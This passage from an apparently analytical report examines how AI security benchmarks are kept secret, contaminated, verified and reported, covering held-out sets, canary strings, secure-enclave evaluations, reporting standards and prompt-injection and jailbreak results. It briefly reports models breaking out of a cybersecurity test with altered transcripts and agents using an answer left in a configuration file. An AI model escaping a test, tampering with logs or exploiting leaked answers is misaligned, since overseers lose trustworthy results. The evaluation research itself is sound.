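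HELM, Stanford's collection of language model tests, is at the open end of both axes. It publishes its prompts, model outputs and scoring code, so anyone can check the results, but developers can also train on the questions. SEAL, a set of rankings by the data company Scale AI, is at the closed end of both. Its hidden questions are hard to train on, but outsiders can't verify the scores, and Scale AI also sells training data to developers. Chatbot Arena, where users vote on pairs of anonymous responses, falls in between. Users keep writing new prompts, so developers can't study them in advance, and the organizers release data afterwards. The team chose these positions by judgment rather than measurement.

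Truong and colleagues recommend keeping a benchmark's content private and its design public. The example they follow is the SAT, the American college admission test, whose publisher keeps current questions secret but releases test specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades.

The proposal is unclear about whether to publish scoring rules. Truong and colleagues classify them as content and want thresholds hidden, but elsewhere list scoring methods among the things to publish. They argue that developers can optimize for a known formula, and cite Chatbot Arena, where Meta reportedly tested 27 versions of a model and published only the strongest. A limit on unpublished trials might have prevented that, but hiding the formula would not have.

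The case for publishing the scoring rule is stronger for security benchmarks. One score of 100% was based on only two readable answers, and Berriche and colleagues could explain it only because they had CTI-Bench's scoring code. It is harder to decide whether to publish an automated judge, since a developer with access to it could train a model to exploit its mistakes. MLCommons, an industry consortium, kept its judge from the developers it tested, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024). A publisher that withholds its judge can still release the judging criteria, the way it sampled the questions and the judge's error rates for each system.

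Truong and colleagues review economic models of hidden evaluation. In Braverman and Garg's model, the best balance between accurate classification and the effort people waste on gaming it requires some randomness. In another, by Ederer and colleagues, an employer announces two possible sets of weights and picks one at random. The publisher of a security ranking might similarly pick at random whether to give most of the weight to jailbreaks or prompt injection, so a cautious developer would work on both. This can beat any fully transparent scheme if the developer dislikes risk and knows better than the publisher which kind of attack it can fix with less effort.

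Other models in the review show drawbacks to secrecy. Ghalme and colleagues show that hiding a rule can make classification less accurate, and Bechavod and colleagues show that groups who share information can infer a hidden rule better than others. The theory therefore supports some uncertainty before a test, but it doesn't determine what to hide and gives little reason for secrecy afterwards. A publisher could draw the weights at random, run the test and then publish them with the results.

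### What a held-out set protects against

Keeping the questions secret prevents less contamination than one might expect. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) distinguish five ways information about an answer can reach a model. The security examples in the table are illustrations.

| Type | Security example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test question was in the training data | Hold the question back |
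| Derivative | The public vulnerability report behind the question was in the training data | Use unpublished sources, or questions that combine several sources |
| Temporal | The model must predict which flaw attackers will use, but its training data includes news of the attack | Ask about events after the training data ends |
| Distributional | The question is new but follows a familiar template | Change details that shouldn't affect the difficulty and compare scores |
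| Acquired | An agent finds the answer during the test | Isolate the test and review the logs |

Holding out a test set can keep models from training on the test itself, but not on the public documents it was built from. This derivative contamination is a particular problem in cybersecurity because test writers often need public documents to establish the right answer. A secret version of EVMbench built from the same public audit reports would therefore still be open to the contamination that OpenZeppelin suspected.

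Acquired answers depend on the particular run, so a benchmark's publisher can't rule them out in advance. NIST describes how agents found a Cybench answer that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file. Logs usually reveal such cases, but they aren't always reliable. Angulo and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which models broke out of a cybersecurity test, and investigators found that the transcripts had been altered.

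Many benchmarks combine public and held-out items. MLCommons' safety benchmark AILuminate has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones for the official test, according to *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*. *Excess Separability* (2026) recommends choosing the held-out items at random when the benchmark is built, so that the two sets are equally difficult and a gap between their scores is easier to interpret.

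Comparing public and held-out scores to check for contamination requires many items. Suppose a benchmark has 80 public and 20 held-out questions, and a model's true success rate is 80% on both. Chance could produce a gap of nearly 20 points, so even substantial contamination might go unnoticed. The check also misses contamination that raises both scores. ISED warns that developers can use published items to generate similar training material, so it argues that only withholding a large proportion of a test set reduces the risk substantially.

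An outsider can inspect the public items but must take the publisher's word that the private ones are similar and haven't leaked. Leaks are hard to prevent because testing a hosted model normally means sending the questions to its developer. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a privacy benchmark for agents that operate computer screens, requires whoever runs the model to promise not to train on the private inputs or keep them longer than the test needs. This promise has to be taken on trust, but without it the private test should not go ahead. The benchmark's protocol also fixes the versions of the dataset, code, prompts and judge, and keeps the judging code and metric definitions public.

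Some publishers add a canary string to their files, a sequence of characters very unlikely to appear elsewhere. If a model reproduces it, the benchmark's files were probably in the training data. *AgentFairBench* (2026) searches responses for exact copies of its 28-character string and for near matches. A copy with one changed character is still about 96% similar (27/28).

A canary string can provide evidence that a model was exposed to a benchmark, but failing to find the string doesn't show that the model wasn't exposed. A developer may have removed the string and kept the questions, or the model may have seen the string without being able to repeat it. AgentFairBench puts the same string in its public files and its private items. Its maintainers would treat a match as a sign of a private leak if the developer never had access to the public files, but this is hard to establish because copies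 of public files spread. A separate string for the private items would give clearer evidence.

### Public code with secret answers

The Deception Benchmark from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, tests whether models can tell vulnerable code from code that only looks dangerous. According to AWS's *The state of AI for security*, the company released all 14,822 samples and the evaluation workflow but withheld the labels. Users run their own system on the samples and send its predictions to AWS. AWS scores 9,695 of them and ignores the other 5,127, which it mixed in so that users can't tell which answers count.

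The unscored samples make it harder to work out labels from repeated submissions, because changing an answer on one of them doesn't affect the score. They also include disputed samples. Several reviewers check each label independently, and if they can't agree, AWS stops scoring the sample instead of changing its label.

AWS withheld the labels but still reported its results in useful detail. It gives the false alarm rate and the rate of missed vulnerabilities for 12 models under two prompts. A single accuracy figure would have hidden the trade-off in GPT-5.4's results. When AWS asked the model to prove that a flaw was exploitable, its false alarm rate fell from 81.0% to 10.1%, but the share of vulnerabilities it missed rose from 1.5% to 33.6%.

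Outsiders can read any sample and judge whether the code is safe, but they can't compare their judgment with AWS's label. They have to trust AWS's labels, its choice of scored samples and its arithmetic. AWS reports that people reviewed 100 randomly chosen scored samples and found no label errors. That is good evidence that errors are uncommon, but at 95% confidence the error rate could still be as high as about 3%, or roughly 290 of the scored samples. AWS also grades one of its own models, Amazon Nova 2 Lite, which came ninth of 12 in accuracy under the stricter prompt, so there is no obvious sign of favoritism.

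The main weakness of withholding labels is that anyone with enough skill can recreate them from the code. A developer could have security experts or several strong models label the samples, then train on those labels. Many samples also come in pairs, one vulnerable and one safe, that differ by a small fix. A user who matched the pairs could ask a model which version is safer, which is easier than judging each one alone.

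AWS tested candidate samples on leading models and discarded those that the models classified easily. The high error rates are therefore partly a result of this selection and don't predict how often a model would be wrong about ordinary code. A model that AWS used for the filtering may also score worse than an equally good one that it didn't use.

### Bringing the model to the data

If the evaluator runs the model on its own computers, the developer never receives the questions. The AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) works this way, according to a July road map (NIST, 2026). Outside organizations supply unpublished datasets and tasks, developers submit models, and NIST runs the models in a closed environment. It then publishes each model's name, dataset, task, metric, score and uncertainty.

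NIST's *FAQs* list AITE's first three subjects as quantum dots, genomics and video events, so it is not yet a security benchmark. The program started with results from a single model. NIST plans to expand it to hundreds of tasks, datasets and domains, and to handle sensitive government data. The same arrangement could suit security tests whose questions are too dangerous to publish.

Readers can check which model NIST tested and on what kind of task, but they must trust NIST to run the test correctly and keep the data secret. They must also trust the organization that supplied the data, which could have mislabeled it or shown it to a developer. Participation is voluntary, so a company can decline if it expects a poor result or worries about handing over its model's weights. NIST warns against assuming that a model will perform similarly on new data and tasks.

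### More detail for fewer readers

Evaluators can also publish a summary and give the sensitive parts to selected readers. ISED proposes three audiences. The public gets enough to understand the results without learning how to carry out an attack. Trusted bodies, such as governments and oversight organizations, can receive more sensitive material under controls. Developers may need the full details of a vulnerability to fix it. FAR.AI follows a similar pattern with the two versions of its leaderboard report.

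For a dangerous dataset, ISED recommends that evaluators publish how they built and validated it, along with descriptive data and perhaps some invented examples. The public can then judge whether the method makes sense but must rely on the trusted readers to check the items. This safeguard fails if those readers never check them, or if the evaluator shares the material only with people who are unlikely to object. Evaluators could reduce this problem by publishing who reviewed the withheld material and what the reviewers concluded. Each additional recipient makes independent criticism more likely but also increases the risk of a leak.

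Some auditors work inside the company they are examining. Trask and colleagues say the outsiders who get access to leading models' weights tend to have close ties to the developer, such as evaluators who work as its employees. Inside access lets an auditor examine what public tests can't, including the model's internal workings and the company's records. The public sees only the report, and the company may have the right to redact it.

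The value of such a report depends on what the company may redact. The conclusions should survive if it can remove only dangerous details and trade secrets, but if it can remove anything confidential, it could cut an embarrassing finding. The auditor can mark each cut, give the reason and state whether the cuts changed the overall impression. Even without redaction, an auditor who depends on the company for future access may soften the findings.

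### Tests that neither side can read

In March 2026, CAISI and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, agreed to research ways of testing AI systems when the model, data or benchmark must stay confidential. The aim is to let evaluators measure a system rigorously without either side disclosing confidential material. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) says that the work should inform voluntary standards. The announcement contains no results.

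OpenMined's software has since run such a test elsewhere. On August 27, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outside evaluators had tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without seeing its weights or showing Google their prompts. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, used AILuminate prompts that no model had processed before, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own prompts.

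The method relies on a secure enclave, a protected environment that encrypts everything in the computer's memory so that the computer's owner can't read it. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. One party starts the enclave, and both ask it for a signed fingerprint of the software it is running.
2. Each party compares the fingerprint with the software it expects. Any change to the software would produce a different one.
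3. The developer uploads the model and the code that runs it, and the evaluator uploads the prompts and test code. Either can hide parts of its code if a check shows that the hidden parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data out.
4. Both approve the code. The enclave runs it and releases the result to whichever party they agreed on.

If everything works, each side can verify what software handled its secrets, but the users must still assume that the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer won't conspire against them. In this pilot, that assumption was weaker than usual because the enclave ran on Google's cloud and Google's services signed and verified the fingerprint. The evaluators therefore relied partly on the company they wanted to hide their prompts from.

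Trask and colleagues acknowledge this gap and two others. Google's code contained proprietary parts that the evaluators could not fully inspect or restrict to approved operations, and outsiders could not rebuild all the system software to confirm its fingerprint. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the setup. The pilot still improves on a 2024 trial that used only a public model and public data, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

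Enclaves can also have ordinary security flaws. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues in a different enclave system, eight of them serious. In one case, the system loaded configuration files after taking the fingerprint, so a malicious insider could have made it run harmful code without changing the fingerprint. Even a flawless enclave would show only that the agreed test ran, not that the prompts were well chosen or the answer key correct.

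### Whether the keeper can be trusted

Any held-out test requires trust in its keeper, who might write bad questions, change the answers after seeing a result or show the test to a favored developer. A public test requires readers to trust that no developer has trained on it. Trust in a held-out test rests mainly on one keeper, who can also submit to checks, rather than on every developer.

One such check is to reveal a random sample of the hidden items. If the keeper chooses the sample, it can leave out the bad items. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) proposes a way to prevent this. The keeper first computes a fingerprint of every item, mixed with a secret random value so that nobody can guess the content, and registers the list with several independent servers. A few seconds later, a public network that no single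 party controls produces a random number, which determines the items that the keeper must reveal. Anyone can check that the revealed items match the earlier fingerprints and the random draw.

If k of n items are bad and the draw reveals m, the probability of revealing at least one bad item is

1 − C(n − k, m) / C(n, m)

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n. With 50 bad items among 1,000, revealing 100 would almost certainly expose at least one. A small benchmark with few errors is harder to check. If four of 120 items were bad, as OpenZeppelin alleged about EVMbench, revealing 12 would catch at least one only about 35% of the time. Revealing 40 would raise this to 81%, but the keeper would then have to replace a third of its secret test.

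The keeper could also register the same data repeatedly and publish only the draw that reveals the fewest bad items. With ten bad items among 1,000 and 100 revealed, its chance of hiding all ten would rise from 35% with one draw to 88% with five. To prevent this, Karamuk and colleagues have the parties agree on a name for the audit in advance, and each honest server accepts only one list under that name. This works if at least one of the required servers is honest and the auditors don't let the keeper switch to a new name.

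The same technique could strengthen the AWS design. If AWS registered fingerprints of its labels and its list of scored samples, it could not change them unnoticed after seeing a competitor's predictions. But the fingerprints wouldn't show whether AWS used the registered items in a particular test, or whether it had registered all its items. An enclave could help with the first problem by comparing the items with their fingerprints as it runs the test.

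None of this can prove that a keeper never showed the questions to a favored developer. A second test on the same subject, with different hidden questions held by another organization, would provide some protection. If one company's model did far better on the first test than on the second, and competing models did not, investigators would have good reason to ask how that company prepared for the first.

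## Reporting standards and how far they are followed

A publisher that keeps its test items secret can still describe the rest of its pipeline. Governments, an industry consortium and independent researchers have proposed what that description should include. Most of their guidance is voluntary. Much of it covers tests of what a model can do, so it suits knowledge tests such as CyberMetric better than tests of jailbreaks or agents.

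### Six documents and whom they bind

On January 30, 2026, NIST released a draft, AI 800-2, that recommends practices for running automated benchmarks and reporting the results. *Best Practice*, published in July by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on that draft. ISED proposes a minimum that every evaluator should disclose. In February 2026, MLCommons published version 0.7 of a method for building jailbreak benchmarks. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a standard for model reports, in which developers describe how they tested a new model. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also sets conditions for developers' tests.

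| Document | Who is bound | Main requirements | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Nobody; voluntary | Define the aim, document the protocol, report uncertainty, qualify claims | Automated benchmarks, mainly of capabilities |
| International Network guide | Nobody; advice for outside evaluators | Keep full logs and settings, check the judge against people | Excludes red teaming, agent tests and the interpretation of results |
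| ISED list | Nobody; a proposal | State purpose, method, model settings, limitations and conflicts of interest | General principles without a form to fill in |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign it | Internal validity, external validity, reproducibility | A reproducible test need not be public |
| MLCommons v0.7 | Nobody; a method for benchmark builders | Classify attacks by mechanism, test with and without the attack | Single-message attacks only |
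| STREAM version 1 | Nobody; voluntary | 28 reporting criteria | Chemical and biological benchmarks |

Signing the EU Code is voluntary, but signatories commit to its conditions. According to the International Network, the Code's third appendix requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity broadly means that a score reflects the model's performance on the test and not a fault in the test itself. SecEval's five-token response limit is such a fault, and reproducing the score would not have removed it.

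NIST does not appear to have finished AI 800-2. The International Network still cited the draft in July, and NIST's latest AI announcements, as of December 5, include no final version. CAISI, the center that wrote the draft, is now NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has meanwhile moved on to testing uplift, which is how much an AI system improves what a person can do. NIST is accepting comments until February 2027 on a draft about these tests, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

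A buyer can make voluntary guidance binding by writing it into a contract. Large customers have the most power to do this, and NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI will help evaluate AI systems for US government purchasing. A smaller company could attach ISED's list and the OWASP vendor criteria to a request for bids.

### What to save during a test

Most of the details a reader needs are easy to save during a test but hard to recover afterwards. The International Network advises evaluators to save the model's inputs and outputs and the judge's logs, and to record the model version, the company hosting it, the exact version of the test code and all the settings. The host matters because two companies can run the same downloadable model at different numerical precisions or with different length limits. Evaluators should also record whether safeguards were on and describe any attempts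 to bypass them.

The guide recommends labeling each log as a debugging run, a development run or a final test. Without these labels, readers may not be able to tell whether a score comes from one planned test or the best of many attempts. Evaluators can also preregister the test, which means fixing its aims and methods before collecting data. A security vendor that had preregistered its scoring weights could not choose them after seeing which product they favored.

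Testers often adjust their prompts to get the best performance from a model. If they use the same questions to adjust the prompts and to calculate the final score, the score will be too high, because they have fitted the prompts to those questions. The International Network suggests using two to five questions for first experiments, 70% to 80% of the questions for adjusting the prompts, and the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score.

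That advice has a serious drawback for a small security benchmark. A quarter of Cybench's 40 tasks is ten, and if a model solved five of them, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 24% to 76%. The guide calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the number of tuning items usually matters more than their share. An evaluator with 40 tasks might do better to tune the prompts on a different benchmark and use all 40 for the final score, even if the prompts then fit slightly less well.

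NIST's draft covers many of the same topics. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that the draft treats internet access during a test as an especially consequential choice and advises against claims beyond what the benchmark covers. The draft also describes automated benchmarks as best suited to structured, verifiable tasks that are stable over time. Many questions about known software flaws fit this description, but attacks on AI systems change as attackers learn.

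According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), NIST suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for individual items, and lists the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. The comment calls for a stronger recommendation on transcripts because nobody can tell from an agent's final score how safely it behaved. CAISI's search for cheating, which depended on stored transcripts, supports this position.

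Even a well-documented test may become unrepeatable if the model that judges its responses is retired. *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and signed by 18 advocacy groups, draws on a test of whether language models steer homebuyers by race. NFHA found that a provider could retire the judge model and break the pipeline, and it asks evaluators to plan for a replacement. One way to prepare is to score the same stored responses with the old judge and its successor while both are available. NFHA also had people check the raw data, and they found invented answers and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed.

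### Accuracy on the test and beyond it

NIST's separate statistical guidance, AI 800-3, published in February 2026, makes the distinction mentioned in the first section between accuracy on the particular questions in a test (benchmark accuracy) and accuracy on the wider population of similar questions (generalized accuracy). According to NIST's *New Report*, the best estimates of the two are often about the same, but their uncertainty can be very different.

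Suppose a benchmark has n questions and the model tries each one K times. Let B be the variance in its chance of success from one question to another, and W the average variance of its results on a single question. If the attempts are independent and the questions are a random sample, the variance of the average score is

- W / (nK) as an estimate of benchmark accuracy
- (B + W/K) / n as an estimate of generalized accuracy

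More attempts reduce the part that comes from W, but only more questions reduce the part that comes from B.

A model that always solved 50 of 100 hacking exercises and never solved the others would have a benchmark accuracy of exactly 50%, with no uncertainty. Its generalized accuracy would still be uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, because another 100 exercises might include more or fewer that it could solve. If the model instead had a 50% chance of solving each exercise, 25 attempts at each would reduce the margin to about two points for both kinds of accuracy.

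NIST also recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, a statistical method that is common in other fields. In a simple version, each AI model has an ability a, each question has a difficulty d, and the chance of success p follows from the difference:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − d

A model's chance of answering a question correctly is 50% when its ability equals the question's difficulty, and about 88% when its ability is 2 units higher. Fitting this formula to all the results at once makes better use of the data than averaging each model's score separately. In NIST's evaluation of 22 models on three general benchmarks, the method gave more precise estimates of generalized accuracy. The method requires extra assumptions, some of which evaluators can check against the data. The estimated difficulties can also help evaluators find faulty questions, such as those with a wrong answer key.

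The same analysis separates models that fail on particular questions from models that fail unpredictably. NIST compares two sets of reasoning questions on which models averaged roughly 83%. On one set, models tended to get the same question right or wrong every time, while on the other, their answers to a single question varied more. Two email filters that each stop 83% of attacks could differ in the same way. One might always miss the same 17%. Its maker could find and fix those cases, but an attacker who found one could keep reusing it. The other might occasionally miss any attack, so an attacker could eventually get almost any malicious email through by sending it repeatedly.

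Generalized accuracy is harder to apply to attacks than to exam questions. Attackers look for whatever works and don't pick at random from a population of similar attacks, so a company may learn little about the attack it will face from a narrow interval around an average.

### How STREAM grades a report

STREAM stands for A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports. McCaslin and colleagues drafted it from an earlier checklist and revised it after comments from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

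| Category | Criteria | Example of what a report should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which results would show that a dangerous capability is present or absent? |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Did anyone compare the automated grader with people? |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Which model version did the testers use, and which safeguards were on? |
| Model performance | 3 | How uncertain is the score, and how many runs is it based on? |
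| Baseline performance | 5 | How well do people do on the same test? |
| Results interpretation | 5 | What evidence would show that the conclusion is wrong? |

Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, so no ordinary test has to meet them all. For example, a test graded only by a model and compared with human experts has to meet 23. A report earns one point for each criterion it meets, half a point for each it partly meets and no points for the rest. A report that gives a score with a 95% confidence interval earns half a point for uncertainty. To earn the full point, it must also state the number of runs and give the interval in text, a table or a clearly labeled graph.

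The information counts only if it is in the model report itself, so a developer gets no credit for a human baseline that appears only in the original benchmark paper. This rule saves readers from assembling the evidence themselves and guards against confusion when a developer has changed the test. OpenAI, for instance, made a multiple-choice biology benchmark open-ended for its o3 report. McCaslin and colleagues accept that such a change can improve a test, but a reader who looked up the original benchmark would find figures for a different task. A developer can withhold details that are too dangerous to publish and still keep its points if it shows those details to an independent body and includes that body's statement in the report.

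A recent chemistry benchmark also shows why the criteria on baselines and thresholds matter. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions on chemistry with both good and bad uses. The best of roughly 30 models were about 67% accurate. With 600 questions, the margin of error on that figure is only about four points, but the figure alone doesn't show whether a model is dangerous. A reader would also want to know how novices and chemists do on the same questions, and what score the evaluators would consider alarming.

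McCaslin and colleagues wrote the first version of STREAM for chemical and biological benchmarks, but expected it to be relatively easy to extend to cybersecurity. This seems right for tests of security skill, because reports need a model version, a confidence interval and a check on the grader whatever the subject. STREAM would need more changes to cover tests of resistance to attack. Under STREAM, developers should report whether they tried to bypass a model's safeguards, since a refusal can hide what the model can do. In a jailbreak benchmark, the bypass attempts are the test itself, so readers need to know much more about them than how long the testers tried.

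### What evaluators leave out

Drawing on earlier reviews, McCaslin and colleagues write that model reports often omit key numbers and basic details of the method. Some reports describe a model as better than the average human without specifying which humans. Others give results only for a model with its safeguards on, which can make the model look less dangerous than it would be after a successful jailbreak.

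The survey of 72 security papers and the audit of eight knowledge benchmarks found similar omissions. All of the papers and some of the benchmarks are older than the documents in the first table, so the counts show a need for reporting standards but not whether evaluators follow the new ones.

ISED's minimum is still a useful measure for individual publications, even those that predate it. FAR.AI's report on its jailbreak leaderboard would do well except on conflicts of interest, because it names no funder. CrowdStrike's article on DeepSeek would do worse on method, because ISED asks for the version and instructions of any judge model, and CrowdStrike did not publish the instructions.

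Some omissions would take a single sentence to fix, such as PromptArmor's undefined "k=5". Such a small gap in a commercial ranking suggests that nobody with the power to reject the ranking had gone through it with a checklist. A company can publish a ranking on its own website without anyone's approval, whereas academic conferences can reject machine learning papers. McCaslin and colleagues point to the reproducibility checklist that the NeurIPS conference introduced in 2019, and to similar requirements that other conferences have since adopted.

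### Rewriting "blocks 99% of attacks"

Imagine that a vendor sells a filter for the email assistant from the first section and advertises that it "blocks 99% of attacks". The slogan is based on a real test in which 990 of 1,000 malicious emails failed. Here is what ISED's minimum would require the vendor to explain:

| Minimum disclosure | What the slogan leaves open |
|---|---|
| Purpose and context | Who was attacking, and what did they want? |
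| Method | Is it 99% of emails or 99% of goals, and who decided that an attack had failed? |
| Model and settings | Which versions of the filter and the assistant did the vendor test? |
| Limitations and uncertainty | How many attacks were there, and which kinds were missing? |
| Conflicts of interest | Did the vendor test its own product? |

A claim that answers these questions might read as follows:

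> In November 2026 we tested version 4.2 of our filter with an email assistant that could read and send mail and look up customer records. We prepared 100 test cases. In each case, an outsider sent ten different emails to try to make the assistant send out customer data. At least one email succeeded in 8 cases with the filter (95% confidence interval: 4% to 15%) and in 21 without it. Two people read the log of every attempt and counted any customer data sent to an outside address as a success. The filter also blocked 12 of 400 harmless emails (3%; interval: 2% to 5%). We did not test attachments, languages other than English, or attackers who adapt to the filter's decisions. We sell the filter and ran the test ourselves. Our technical report gives the assistant's exact model version, all settings and the result of each case. We are withholding the attack emails while we fix the weaknesses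 they exposed.

The original 99% figure was correct, since only ten of the 1,000 emails succeeded. But those ten were spread over eight of the 100 cases, so an attacker with ten tries had an 8% chance of success. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 emails succeeded without the filter. The assistant alone would then have resisted 97% of them, and the filter would have prevented 20 successful attacks rather than 990.

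A spot check would be too weak to replace reading all 1,000 logs when the success rate is this low. If the reviewers had checked 200 random verdicts from an automated judge and found no mistakes, up to about 1.5% of all its verdicts could still be wrong, which is up to about 15 emails, compared with ten known successes.

Few advertisements have room for such a long statement, but they could use a shorter one that links to the full version: "In our own test, attackers with ten tries got customer data in 8 of 100 cases, compared with 21 without the filter."

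### Box-ticking, gaming and cost

A vendor could fill in every field of a checklist without telling readers anything useful. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing vague questions with specific ones that are hard to answer with empty phrases. For instance, they ask what experience the question writers had and whether someone independent reviewed the answer key, rather than how the developer built the test.

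McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge, however, that a report can meet their standard even if the evaluation is highly flawed, as long as it gives outside readers enough information to notice the flaws. This safeguard depends on someone with the necessary expertise reading the report. A developer that did not test a model under alternative conditions can also get full credit for that criterion by explaining why. This is fair when the extra tests would have been pointless, but a stock excuse could earn the same credit.

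ISED warns that overly rigid approaches could encourage gaming or limit innovation. It expects evaluators to use templates more, including one from CAISI, but wants the templates to stay flexible. However, reports become harder to compare when each evaluator decides which fields apply.

Adding up points probably creates a bigger risk of gaming than fixed fields do. If every STREAM criterion has the same weight, a report loses no more for omitting the exact model version than for omitting a forecast of future performance, even though a missing forecast is a minor inconvenience and a missing version can make the test impossible to rerun. A buyer could avoid this by disregarding any claim that lacks a few essentials, such as the model version, the attempt budget and the judge's error rates, whatever its total score.

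Graders may also disagree about what deserves half a point. Before finishing STREAM, its developers had five people score two model reports, then clarified the wording. This is a reasonable way to find unclear questions, but two reports are too few to show how consistent grades would be in general.

McCaslin and colleagues respond to concerns about the effort of reporting by arguing that an evaluator can meet many of the criteria in a few sentences, and that their three-page template might even save time. This is convincing for facts the evaluator already has, such as the number of questions, but less so for human baselines or repeated runs, which can cost more than the original test. ISED proposes that the amount of disclosure should depend on the risk, so an assistant with access to customer records would need a fuller report than one that suggests recipes.

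The International Network does not say which practices an evaluator with little money should prioritize. A sensible rule would be to start by saving what nobody can recover later, such as the raw outputs, the model version and the settings. An evaluator who saved only the score may have to repeat the whole test to calculate a confidence interval or check the judge, and by then the provider may have retired the model.

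### The gap for attacks and agents

Neither of the two main guides to automated benchmarks fully covers resistance to attack. The International Network's guide excludes red teaming, even when it is automated. NIST's draft focuses on capabilities, although the Princeton University researchers quote a passage in which NIST also applies many of the practices to robustness.

The MLCommons method comes closest to filling the gap. Benchmark builders first classify jailbreaks by how they manipulate the model, putting each attack in exactly one category. Laboratories that use the same categories can then compare which kinds of attack they tested, which they can't do if each reports only a score for "jailbreaks". Builders also document how they generated each prompt and chose among its variants, and they test every system with and without the attack. They measure the judge's accuracy separately for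 each family of attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues also recommended measuring it for each system, which the MLCommons method does not do.

MLCommons describes this as groundwork, not a benchmark release. The method covers only single-message attacks, so it leaves out longer conversations and instructions hidden in the material an agent works with. The rule of one category per attack may also be hard to apply to attacks that combine techniques. FAR.AI's attackers used several techniques in one jailbreak, and a benchmark builder would have to decide which of them defines the category.

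Agent tests need still more detail because the result depends on the agent's tools, permissions and environment. The International Network leaves these tests to other documents, including NIST's draft, which covers agents. STREAM's criteria include a description of the agent's tools, the software around it and the environment in which it runs. If STREAM were adapted to such tests, that description would show readers, for example, whether the email assistant could send messages without approval.

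The Princeton University researchers argue that NIST's draft should also treat reliability as a goal in its own right. They tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and gave agents each task five times. The same agent often succeeded on one run and failed on the next under identical conditions. Agents often handled technical failures well, such as a service that didn't respond, but failed when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. Reliability improved only slightly between early 2024 and late 2025, while accuracy rose steadily. The researchers call these findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks.

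They also want evaluators to report how serious each failure was. An attack success rate (ASR) counts leaking one customer's phone number the same as leaking the whole customer list, but a company would regard the second as far worse. To measure severity, the researchers had a language model read full transcripts, look for broken rules and quote the evidence. Security evaluators could do the same, provided they checked the model's judgments against people's too.

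Five runs per task are enough to reveal that an agent's behavior often varies between runs, but they would usually miss an attack that works only 1% of the time. A reporting standard for attacks on agents would therefore have to cover the number of attempts allowed and the reason for choosing that number. ISED already calls for evaluators to distinguish a single trial from repeated attempts to get a forbidden answer, but it doesn't specify how to report the number of attempts.

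Between them, existing documents already cover most of the other details that such a standard would need. The exception is how often a defense blocks harmless requests. ISED's list, STREAM's criteria and the International Network's guide do not require reporting this false alarm rate.

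## Matching a benchmark to the deployment

Even if a vendor follows every reporting standard and others reproduce its score exactly, the score may not apply to the buyer's system. The company with the email assistant wants to know whether an outsider can get its customer records. Most published tests used different tasks, safeguards and attackers, so it is uncertain whether their results apply to the company's assistant. Fortune (2026) reported in April that basic questions remained unsettled, including what it means to measure an AI system's security and how the measurement should differ between uses.

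### The same model with and without safeguards

In its July 2026 system card, or model report, for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic gives prompt injection results for coding agents with and without one of its safeguards. The safeguard is a set of probes that inspect what an agent's tools return before the model acts on it, and flag text that looks like a hidden instruction.

An automated attacker from Gray Swan made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. These are the results for models that reasoned before acting:

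| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios with a success, no safeguards | Scenarios with a success, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 23 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.09% | 7 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

For Opus 5, the probes cut successful attempts from about 45 in 8,000 to about 14. Anthropic says it runs the probes in many of its products, but a company that builds its own assistant on one of these models can't assume it gets them too. The company should ask the provider which column describes what it is buying.

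The safeguards can also change how models compare. Without safeguards, attackers succeeded in nearly twice as many scenarios against Opus 5 as against Sonnet 5, but with them the difference was one scenario, which is too small to rank the models. The effect of switching off reasoning also varied by model. It raised the attack success rate on Opus 4.8 from 7.03% to 17.44%, but lowered it slightly on Opus 5, from 0.56% to 0.41%.

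Results from coding agents may not apply to agents that do other work. VentureBeat reports that an attack on the older Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment without safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface instead, attackers with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, so the test may have had only 14 scenarios. If so, the results with and without safeguards differed by only three scenarios. Even then, someone who read only the coding result would have badly underestimated the risk of the graphical interface.

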